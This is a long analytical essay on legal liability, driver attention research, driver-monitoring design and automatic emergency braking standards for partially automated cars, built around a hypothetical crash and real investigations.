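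The article would apply strict liability to driverless cars, which replace human care, and negligence to driver-assisting cars, which supplement it and leave the driver in ultimate control. Negligence would therefore apply in Dana's case, because she formally kept control. But in practice nobody was giving the man any attention while she felt around for her glasses, and the maker had designed the car to keep going anyway. The theory is also hard to accept if the machine is much better than a human driver at avoiding people, since many pedestrians would happily give up authentic human care for a lower risk of being hit.

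### Defending negligence

Defenders of negligence don't deny that the man deserves help. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly resembles older products and that courts can adapt existing tort law to it. For example, he would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Smart and colleagues find the case for strict liability compelling in some settings, but they would also look for fault when a system behaves unpredictably, by asking whether its developers tested it properly and told buyers and users what it couldn't do. That test suits failures of perception better than Dana's crash, in which the software had recognised the danger.

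The economic objection concerns benefits that the maker can't charge for. Suppose a driver assistance system costs $490 to make and is worth $500 to a buyer. It prevents injuries to other people worth $60 per car, but even with every reasonable precaution it causes injuries worth $20. Under negligence, a careful maker pays nothing for those injuries and can sell the system for $495. Under full strict liability, it must charge at least $510, so nobody buys the system and society loses a net benefit of $50 per car.

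The arithmetic is right, but under negligence the system stays on sale because the people who suffer the $20 of injuries bear the loss themselves. A government that wanted the $60 benefit could subsidise the system and still compensate them. Insurers could also lower premiums for cars that cause fewer crashes. The objection is more serious for AI that produces large benefits for people who never pay for it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan raises this objection for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and defends negligence partly because it takes such benefits into account.

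He would still relax the rules of proof. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. He also warns that the prospect of liability can deter developers from investigating and disclosing risks, a problem he thinks only regulation in advance can fix. The same worry applies to a carmaker deciding how closely to study its logs.

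Who pays can influence which machines companies build. Bertolini and Riccaboni argue that making the owner pay favours cars with a self-driving mode that people can switch on and off, while making the producer pay favours cars with no human controls at all. If they are right, owner liability would keep more people in Dana's position. They also think that the European rules of 2020, under which owners bore much of the cost, would slow the adoption of automated cars.

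### Would drivers take less care?

If the man gets paid regardless of what Dana did, she may have less reason to watch the road. Bertolini and Riccaboni acknowledge that strict liability for owners does little to change how people drive and could encourage carelessness. American studies of no-fault car insurance, which limits lawsuits between drivers, have had mixed results. In 2001, David Loughran of the RAND Corporation found no significant increase in accidents, while J. David Cummins and two colleagues found more fatal crashes.

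The danger is probably small in Dana's case, for the same reasons that comparative fault is unlikely to make her careless. In the $10 million example, her insurer pays $100,000 whether liability is several or joint. Several liability therefore leaves the man $6.6 million short without giving Dana any more reason to look up.

The maker's incentives depend more on what happens after the first payment. If Dana's insurer pays the man and never pursues the maker, the maker has no financial reason to add a $3 chime. Because proving a defect is expensive, an insurer will probably sue over $10 million but not over a small repair. Roussou and colleagues therefore recommend giving insurers quick access to a standard set of crash data and imposing deadlines for settling claims against manufacturers. An insurer with records from hundreds of similar small crashes could also combine its claims, which no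 single victim could do.

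## Can a person supervise a machine that is almost always right?

Paying the injured man first doesn't settle who should bear the cost in the end. People disagree about that partly because they make different assumptions about whether ordinary drivers can keep watching the road in a car that seldom errs. If drivers can, it is fair to blame Dana for looking down, and the threat of blame may keep others watching. If they can't, blaming her will change very little, and the maker has designed a car that relies on drivers' attention when it could have predicted that their attention would lapse.

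The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then rely on those same people to catch the machine's mistakes. She called this an irony of automation. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) applies the idea to Level 2 driving.

### Four ways attention fails

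In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed targets late in their watches. He had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. This decline in vigilance comes from watching for rare events over a long period, and it happens even when the watcher has no automated system to rely on.

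Automation complacency depends on how consistently the machine performs. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simple flight simulator while software monitored the engine gauges. Those whose software performed consistently caught far fewer of its failures than those whose software varied between good and poor performance. But people did well when their only task was to watch the gauges. Complacency therefore seems to be partly a way of directing attention where it looks most useful, which is sensible as long as the machine works.

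A supervisor's lapses in attention can also cancel out improvements in the machine. Suppose a car meets a hazard it can't handle once every 20,000 miles, and its driver catches 95 per cent of these, which leaves one crash every 400,000 miles. Engineers then make the system ten times better, so it fails only once every 200,000 miles. If the driver, who may now go a decade without seeing a failure, catches only half of them, the car still crashes once every 400,000 miles.

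Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with students on a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid missed about two-fifths of the events it failed to flag, while students without one missed almost none, although both groups had the same accurate gauges. A driver can make the same mistake by assuming the road is clear because the car gives no warning.

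The remaining problem is that a supervisor can lose track of the situation. A driver needs to notice what is around the car, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. Someone who has been looking elsewhere must rebuild all of this after looking up. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that people glanced at the speedometer less often when the car was driving. They had less reason to check their speed, but they would need to know it to take over.

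The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) treats research of this kind as conclusive and calls people "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks". That is true on average, but the laboratory work can't establish how often an ordinary driver would fail to see a van stopped in the lane, because a van is harder to miss than a double jump on a dial.

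### How quickly drivers take over

Most takeover studies concern conditional automation. Researchers usually measure the time from the takeover request to the first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. In the largest meta-analysis it discusses, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars gave a shorter average of 1.14 seconds, but these were test drivers whose job was to be ready.

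In one experiment, dense traffic slowed young drivers' responses more than talking on the phone did. They took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, while talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds.

For safety, the slowest drivers matter more than the average. In another experiment, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency. If drivers had ten seconds to respond and one in 100 needed longer, a fleet that issued a million requests a year would get 10,000 late responses.

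Researchers whose studies Liang and colleagues reviewed recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over. On average, they allowed about 6 seconds beyond the 2.65 that drivers took to respond, because a driver who has touched the wheel still has to deal with the hazard. The total is nearly 9 seconds, so the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157 seem reasonable for a typical driver but short for a slow one. With much longer notice, drivers who see nothing wrong may dismiss the request as a false alarm.

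People who take over from a machine quickly may still do it badly. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, covering 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and braking, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. An emergency can make people react both quickly and roughly, so this doesn't prove that faster takeovers cause the crashes.

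At Level 2, the driver often gets no request to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on what happens then. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was just keeping to a lane or following traffic. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6 per cent of cases. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, and braking often switches the system off, so the percentage doesn't measure how far ahead drivers were looking. It does suggest that many of them noticed something and acted without waiting for the system to disengage.

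Acting did not end the danger immediately. In 2,031 of these cases the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, or how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Brakes take time to work, so some of this would happen even with a perfectly alert driver. Roughly three-quarters of the conflicts were over within five seconds.

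This evidence about drivers who took over is encouraging, but it leaves out drivers who never noticed a hazard. Many of the recordings also came from volunteers who had installed openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, in their cars and who may understand the technology better than most people.

### Weeks of use

Drivers' habits change as they get used to a system. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) recorded 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders to apply force to the wheel. Each series of reminders began with only a visual one. If the driver ignored it, the warnings escalated to a lockout, as they had in George McGee's car.

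| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers learned to respond to the reminders before they became unpleasant, and learned how much they could do in the meantime. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. Drivers also spent more time looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving.

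Lockouts may well have taught some people to respond, but the study had no comparison group, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Ten of the 14 drivers never had one, which is some evidence that most people follow a system's rules fairly well, although these rules concerned drivers' hands and not where they looked.

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which worked on the Tesla study, also took part in a study of Volvo's Pilot Assist. Three groups of drivers used different versions of the software. The researcher Reagan reports in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the technology "was linked to more distraction for all three". The NTSB cites several other road studies in which drivers used phones and screens more, or looked away for longer, when Level 2 was on.

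Some of that difference may come from when people use these systems. A driver who wants to answer a message might switch on the steering assistance first, and drivers often choose easy roads for automation. The assistance would then be correlated with distraction without causing all of it. This only partly excuses the maker, because drivers who switch the feature on in order to look away are still not watching the road while it runs.

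### Crash records

If drivers were supervising very badly, cars with partial automation might crash noticeably more often than similar cars without it. IIHS (2024) reports no such increase in two sets of American data on Nissan and BMW vehicles, but no convincing benefit either. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles, and adding Nissan's partial automation did not reduce them further.

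Police records show fewer crashes among Rogues with partial automation, but the automation may not be the reason. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than those with no crash-avoidance features, and Rogues with partial automation had 62 per cent fewer. The apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where people seldom use the system, and the differences were greatest in the dark. Jessica Cicchino, who did the analysis, found that the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

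Neither dataset recorded whether the automation was on when the car crashed, and the cars were five to eleven years old by 2024. The institute's view hasn't changed with newer data. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (June 2026), IIHS vice president Jessica Jermakian says of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit". By contrast, IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports growing benefits from features such as emergency braking on Mazdas.

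These findings both help and hurt the maker. Since crashes haven't visibly increased, most drivers are presumably catching most of what their cars miss, so a maker can argue that relying on drivers was reasonable. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's warning that liability would discourage safety technology is much less persuasive if the feature in question prevents few crashes.

### Monitoring the driver

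Carmakers usually respond to inattention by monitoring the driver. The older method uses a steering-wheel sensor, which let McGee count as attentive while he was looking for his phone. It also annoys drivers who are complying. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, among first-stage reminders where the video was clear enough to tell, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when about half began. Drivers also sometimes silenced a reminder with a knee.

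Mukherjee and colleagues discuss 103 earlier interviews with Tesla users, who described the hands-on check as easy to get around or misunderstand. Some users knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or didn't understand its limits.

Cameras can track a driver's head and eyes, but how well they work depends on the rule the software applies. The NTSB investigated two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked, and three people died.

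Ford's software issued a first alert after the driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. In San Antonio, the driver spent the last five seconds before impact looking back and forth between the central screen and the road.

| Where the San Antonio driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
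| Road | 0.2 |

Each glance at the road restarted the five-second count, so the driver could look away for four of the last five seconds without setting off an alert. He had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The investigators estimate he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

In Philadelphia the driver had been drinking and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The camera data showed her looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds, but an image showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB thinks she was probably using her phone. When investigators had another driver look at a phone held in the same position, the software classified him as looking at the windscreen every time.

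She too had received an alert, 26 seconds before impact. In both cars, the monitoring detected inattention less than half a minute before the crash, but the alert did not restore the driver's attention for long. The NTSB wants Ford to count short glances over a longer period, and to distinguish drivers watching the road from those looking at an object between them and the road.

Even a good camera might not have alerted Dana in time. Her car hit the man five seconds after it first detected the van. If she had looked down just as the car detected the van, an alert set to sound after five seconds of looking away would have sounded on impact. A 3.5-second limit would have alerted her 25 metres before impact, too late to react and stop. Monitoring works better against long or repeated distraction than against a single badly timed glance.

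### What the rules require

The United States has no federal standard for what a driver monitoring system must detect. In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require every new car with partial automation to have systems that limit disengagement, complacency and misuse. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that NHTSA was then escalating its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after a series of crashes.

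European rules are stricter. Since July 2026 EU law has required every newly registered car, automated or not, to have a distraction warning. Above 50 km/h the warning must alert a driver who has been looking down for about 3.5 seconds, though the driver can switch it off for the trip. UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems in Europe and several other markets, requires the car to check that the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings. Euro NCAP, a consumer testing programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that track the driver's eyes or head and detect repeated short glances as well as long ones.

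American carmakers face pressure mainly from ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety set out its tests in *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024). According to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024), only one system in the first round was rated "acceptable", and Lexus had offered it on only a small number of cars. General Motors' camera-based Super Cruise was rated "marginal", so a camera by itself is weak evidence that a maker took reasonable care.

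Another approach is to give the driver more to do. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in a simulator whose automation sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one mode, the driver and the software always steered together. In the other, the software steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over. People reacted faster and kept a larger safety margin when they shared the steering. The researchers call their results preliminary because the participants were all young people from one university community, had no pedals and knew the automation might fail.

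Shared steering may also change drivers' habits. A survey described in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* found that owners whose cars allow it were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These answers were self-reported, and cautious drivers may have been more likely to choose those cars.

### Inability and choice

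The NTSB separates unintentional disengagement, such as a wandering mind, from intentional misuse, such as texting or watching videos. Rafaela Vasquez's streaming of a television show was intentional misuse, regardless of what vigilance research shows about long shifts, because leaving a show off doesn't require exceptional concentration. The Philadelphia driver had also made several choices, including drinking before she drove.

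The San Antonio driver is harder to classify. He was probably using the car's navigation screen, and each of his last three glances at it lasted less than two seconds, the maximum in NHTSA's design guidelines for such screens. No single glance was plainly careless, but together they left him almost no time to see the road. McGee chose to make a phone call but dropped the phone by accident. Dana also chose to look for her glasses, but her search was brief and ordinary.

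Whether a supervising driver's mind wandered or the driver chose to text should affect the driver's share of the fault much more than the maker's duty. Blame is fair when a person could easily have done otherwise, which is less true of someone whose mind drifts after an hour of uneventful motorway. But the maker can predict both lapses, so it has to design for both, even though drivers who text could have stopped.

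Most drivers seem able to supervise a Level 2 car most of the time, and many step in before it fails. But no study has found that people can do this for months without lapses, and across a million cars even rare lapses will coincide with hazards. A maker therefore can't defend its design by showing that a typical driver usually pays attention. Nor can a driver who watched television for twenty minutes use Mackworth's research on lapses of attention as an excuse.

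### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful missing data would compare the same people's crash rates on similar roads with the automation on and off. Small studies can't provide this because crashes are too rare. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so the 12,161 Autopilot miles that Mueller and colleagues observed would have about a 1 in 40 chance of including one.

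Carmakers have far more miles, but their records are incomplete. Ford's BlueCruise module recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash and only the two seconds before the one in Philadelphia. No American rule requires carmakers to record whether partial automation was on, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a rule. With complete records, a company could also test its safeguards properly, by using a software update to give a random half of its cars stricter monitoring and comparing the two groups' crashes over the following year.

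Researchers would need a different experiment to tell whether drivers can't stay attentive or choose not to. They could pay drivers to supervise a reliable car for several hours with no phone in reach, then stage one obvious hazard that the car ignores. The simulator trials by George and colleagues can't be used to settle this because each lasted under two minutes and included a failure. If people who were trying hard still missed the hazard often, blaming drivers like Dana would be difficult to justify. If nearly all of them caught it, the problem would mostly be how drivers choose to use their attention, and makers would have more reason to focus on preventing deliberate misuse.

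## When should the machine have warned or acted on its own?

Even if most drivers supervise well most of the time, a few will be looking away when a hazard appears. The car's designers decide in advance what it does then. Dana's car predicted the collision 50 metres from the van, and its designers had four main options for that moment.

| Response at 50 metres | Result in Dana's crash | Cost when nothing is there |
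|---|---|---|
| Silence | Impact at 60 km/h | None |
| A chime | Dana has about 1.8 seconds to look up and reach the brake | A distraction, and less trust in the next chime |
| Gentle slowing at 3 m/s² | Car stops about 4 metres short | Irritation, and a slight risk from traffic behind |
| Full braking | Car stops about 30 metres short | A jolt, and sometimes a rear-end crash |

Gentle slowing works here only because the prediction came early. If the car had started slowing with 25 metres left, gentle slowing would have led to an impact at about 41 km/h, while full braking would still have stopped the car.

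A designer can also combine the options. The car could have chimed at 50 metres, given Dana a second and a half to respond, and then braked fully with 25 metres left. Waiting helps filter out false alarms, because some apparent hazards move away or turn out to be shadows. But the car gets closer to the hazard while it waits, and in Tempe, Uber's software predicted the collision so late that it had no time to spare for its one-second hold.

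### Setting the threshold

Collision software typically estimates how likely a collision is and responds once the estimate passes a threshold engineers have chosen. A lower threshold catches more real hazards but produces more false alarms. Better sensors can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms, but with a given set of sensors the designer has to accept more of one to get less of the other.

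The figures below are invented. They describe a fleet of 100,000 cars that meets 100 genuine hazards in a year.

| Threshold | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 600 | 9% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 8,910 | 1% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 98,901 | 0.1% |

False alarms multiply quickly because harmless situations vastly outnumber dangerous ones. At the middle threshold, 99 of every 100 alarms are false, but each driver would get a false alarm only about once in 11 years. At the low threshold, each driver would get one about once a year, which is tolerable for a chime but frightening for an emergency stop on a motorway.

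### When is it worth braking?

The Hand formula can be adapted to a single alarm. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is genuine and *q* the chance that the person would catch a genuine hazard unaided. *L* is the loss from a collision and *F* the cost of a false intervention. Braking helps only if the hazard is genuine and the person would have missed it, so its expected benefit is *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If braking would prevent the harm, it is worth it when

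*p*(1 − *q*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

Take an invented example in which the chance of a genuine hazard (*p*) is 1 per cent, the loss it would cause (*L*) is $10 million and the cost of a needless intervention (*F*) is $20,000. If *q* is the chance that the person would catch a genuine hazard unaided, the expected benefit of intervening is $100,000 × (1 − *q*) and the expected cost is $19,800. The two are equal when the person would miss 19.8 per cent of genuine hazards, so deferring is better only if the person would catch more than about 80 per cent of them.

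The answer is very sensitive to the inputs.

| *p* | *L* | *F* | Deferring pays if the person would catch more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $20,000 | 80% |
| 1% | $10 million | $2,000 | 98% |
| 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | 1% |
| 9% | $10 million | $20,000 | 98% |
| 0.1% | $10 million | $20,000 | 0% (deferring always pays) |

A cost of $20,000 per needless stop would be right if one stop in ten caused a $200,000 rear-end crash. That seems pessimistic for most roads, but $20,000 may be too low on a crowded motorway at 120 km/h.

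The calculation can also mislead a plaintiff's lawyer who uses an average. Suppose drivers would catch half of genuine hazards. Braking at every high-threshold alarm would then prevent $300 million of losses at a cost of $12 million, while braking at every middle-threshold alarm would prevent $450 million at a cost of $178 million. The middle threshold prevents more in losses than it costs overall, but moving to it from the high threshold saves another $150 million and costs another $166 million. Economists apply Hand's formula to each additional precaution for this reason, and a lawyer who argues that the car should have been more sensitive needs to show that the additional alarms would have prevented more in losses than they cost.

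### A cheap warning

A chime costs much less than a needless emergency stop, but it works only if the person responds in time. Suppose a false chime costs $20 in annoyance and lost trust, and half of the drivers who would otherwise have missed the hazard respond in time. With the same 1 per cent chance that the hazard is real, the expected benefit is $50,000 × (1 − *q*) and the expected cost is $19.80. Silence is better only if the driver would catch more than 99.96 per cent of genuine hazards.

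Even if false chimes made drivers so sceptical that only one in 20 responded, silence would be justified only if drivers caught 99.6 per cent of hazards on their own. The case for a chime is weak only when it comes too late for anyone to act on, or when chimes are so frequent that drivers switch the system off.

On these numbers, braking is better if the driver would catch fewer than about 60 per cent of hazards. Between 60 and 99.96 per cent, the chime is better, because braking would mostly duplicate what the driver would do anyway. A car equipped to do both can chime first and brake later if it predicts the collision early enough.

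### Showing that the driver was likely to be watching

A maker that defends its system's silence by saying the driver was supposed to be watching is assuming a high *q*, and it must be able to show that this assumption was reasonable. The manual is poor evidence, because it describes what drivers ought to do. Road trials and fleet records of how drivers responded to real hazards would be much better. Tesla would have had trouble claiming a high *q* for George McGee after his 23 strikeouts.

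The injured man would normally still have to prove that the maker had been careless. In a California design-defect claim, however, once he shows that the design caused his injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978).

Even an accurate average can hide a bad design. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 alarms, of which 1 per cent are genuine, and a camera records where each driver was looking. These figures are also invented, and the loss and cost are still $10 million and $20,000.

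| | Driver looking at the road | Driver looking away |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Genuine hazards | 90 | 10 |
| Share the driver would catch | 99% | 20% |
| Losses that braking would prevent | $9 million | $80 million |
| Cost of false interventions | $178 million | $20 million |

A maker with a working camera can't rely on what the average driver would do when the maker could have known that this driver was looking at the floor. Deferring appears right on average, because these drivers would catch 91 per cent of hazards and the break-even point is 80 per cent. But if the car braked only when the driver was looking away, it would prevent $80 million of losses at a cost of $20 million. This depends on the camera being right, and Ford's probably recorded a driver looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel as looking at the road.

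### What emergency braking achieves

Automatic emergency braking is the main example of a car acting without its driver, and it prevents many crashes. The largest American study is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. It matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 per cent less often than cars without it. The reduction grew from 46 per cent in the oldest models to 52 per cent in the newest.

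Every car with emergency braking in the study also had a forward collision warning, so the 49 per cent figure doesn't separate the effect of the brakes from that of the warning. The researchers also didn't know whether drivers had switched the systems off, which could make the benefit look smaller than it is. They counted only the crashes that were prevented, not those that braking made less severe. A later analysis, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*, found up to 60 per cent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, with the largest reduction in models from 2021 to 2023.

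The benefit for pedestrians is smaller and less certain. PARTS found 9 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 14 per cent. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) had reported 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. Part of the gap may come from cyclists, whom some of these systems were not designed to detect. The PARTS researchers' adjustment for other differences also lowered their figure, from the reduction of about 26 per cent implied by the raw counts.

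On unlit roads at night, IIHS found no difference between cars with pedestrian braking and cars without it. PARTS had too few cases to settle the point. Newer cars perform better in tests. AAA, the American motoring association, reports in *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025) that the cars it tested avoided a pedestrian at night 60 per cent of the time, up from zero in 2019. But the cars were going only 25 mph on a closed course, with a robotic adult crossing in front of them (Carrier Management, 2025).

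IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) warns that reflective clothing, which people wear so that drivers can see them, may hide them from some crash prevention systems. If the man unloading his van had followed safety advice and worn a reflective vest, he might have been less likely to be detected.

Results also depend on the angle of the other vehicle. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that all four 2026 models AAA tested at junctions avoided a collision in the standard scenarios, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. This gives some support to Tesla's argument that no 2019 car would have braked for the side of a parked Tahoe, although a turning car is a harder target than a parked one.

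Vehicles of the same type can also perform very differently. IIHS (2026) gave many cargo vans and heavy pickups marginal or poor ratings for avoiding crashes, but at least one vehicle did well in each test. A plaintiff who has to propose a safer design would start with one of the vehicles that did well.

### Braking for nothing

Drivers have complained for years about phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no visible reason. In late 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, following 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking with driver assistance on. That month it also opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Hondas, following 278 complaints about their emergency braking, six of which alleged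 a collision with minor injuries.

These numbers don't measure how often the cars braked wrongly. Many drivers never complain, and some who do may have missed a real hazard. Complaints also don't provide a value for *p*, because people don't write to the regulator when a stop saves a cyclist. Engineers could estimate *p* from the makers' own logs by reviewing a sample of interventions on video.

Crash studies can also overlook the harm from false braking. In its pedestrian analysis, PARTS used crashes in which another vehicle had hit the car from behind as its comparison group. If pedestrian braking sometimes stops a car for no reason and causes such a crash, that crash enlarges the comparison group and makes the feature look more effective. The distortion is probably small, but a study designed this way can't show that false braking is rare.

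### The American braking standard

Nearly all new American cars now have automatic emergency braking. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it to at least 95 per cent of their vehicles, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have done so for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The promise set a low standard, because a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in a test at 25 mph. A qualifying car might therefore still hit a stopped vehicle at 15 mph, though many current systems do much better.

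The federal standard, FMVSS 127, is far more demanding. Congress ordered a rule for systems that warn the driver and then brake if the driver doesn't, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) set out its main requirements in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must engage at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA expected the standard to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

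The rule also tests for false braking, for example by driving the car between two parked vehicles. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, still challenged the rule in court in January 2025. Its president, John Bozzella, had predicted that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The court put the case on hold in February while the new administration reviewed the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026, according to Harris and colleagues.

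The standard is legally in effect, after amendments described in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), but large carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, so the 2029 date stands for now.

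Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes one group complaining that the same department is fast-tracking autonomous vehicles, which depend on automatic braking. The comparison is only partly fair, because a robotaxi may carry much more expensive sensors than a family car.

Dana's crash would be an easy case under the standard. Her car was going 37 mph toward a van stopped in its lane, so a compliant car would have had to avoid hitting it. McGee's crash would be a harder case, because the standard's tests use a vehicle facing the same way in the same lane, and the Tahoe was side-on to McGee's car, beyond a junction.

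The maker of Dana's car could point out that the deadline hasn't arrived and that the regulator itself thinks the technology needs more time. That answer would be reasonable for a crash at 60 mph on a dark road, but it is much weaker at 37 mph in daylight, where systems already work well. And under federal law, even complying with a vehicle safety standard doesn't by itself exempt a maker from common-law liability.

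### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident losses should generally fall on whoever could have avoided them at the lowest cost, because that party has the best reason and the best opportunity to prevent the next accident. In Dana's crash, that could be Dana or the maker. Dana could easily have glanced up, but she couldn't know which second mattered, so she would have had to watch the road on every trip for years. The maker could have added a chime for about $3, using the invented figures from earlier.

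The comparison is a little unfair to the maker, because watching the road also protects against hazards the car can't detect, and Dana had already agreed to do it. The two precautions also work together, since a chime is useless unless someone responds. Economists therefore ask which rule would make both parties take care.

Suppose a car costs $100 more with emergency braking, and watching closely costs its driver the equivalent of $200 in effort over the car's life. The totals below, which are invented, add these costs to the expected accident losses per car.

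| | Driver watches casually | Driver watches closely |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency braking | $1,000 | $300 losses + $200 = $500 |
| Emergency braking | $300 losses + $100 = $400 | $50 losses + $300 = $350 |

The total cost is lowest when the maker fits the brakes and the driver watches closely. If the maker always pays for accidents and the driver never does, the maker fits the brakes but the driver relaxes, and the total is $400. If the driver always pays, she watches closely, but the maker can save $100 by leaving out the brakes unless buyers will pay for them. Without the brakes, the total is $500. If each is liable for failing to take their own worthwhile precaution, both take care and the total is $350. The injured then bear the remaining $50 of losses, because nobody was careless.

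Each party's care can also give the other a reason to relax. Close watching prevents $700 of losses in a car without emergency braking, but only $250 in a car with it. A driver who watches less in the safer car is partly responding to a real drop in what her attention achieves. The brakes prevent $700 of losses if the driver is casual and $250 if she is careful, so a maker that assumes drivers are careful will undervalue the brakes. In this example they are worth spending $100 on either way, so the maker can't justify leaving them out even by proving that drivers are attentive.

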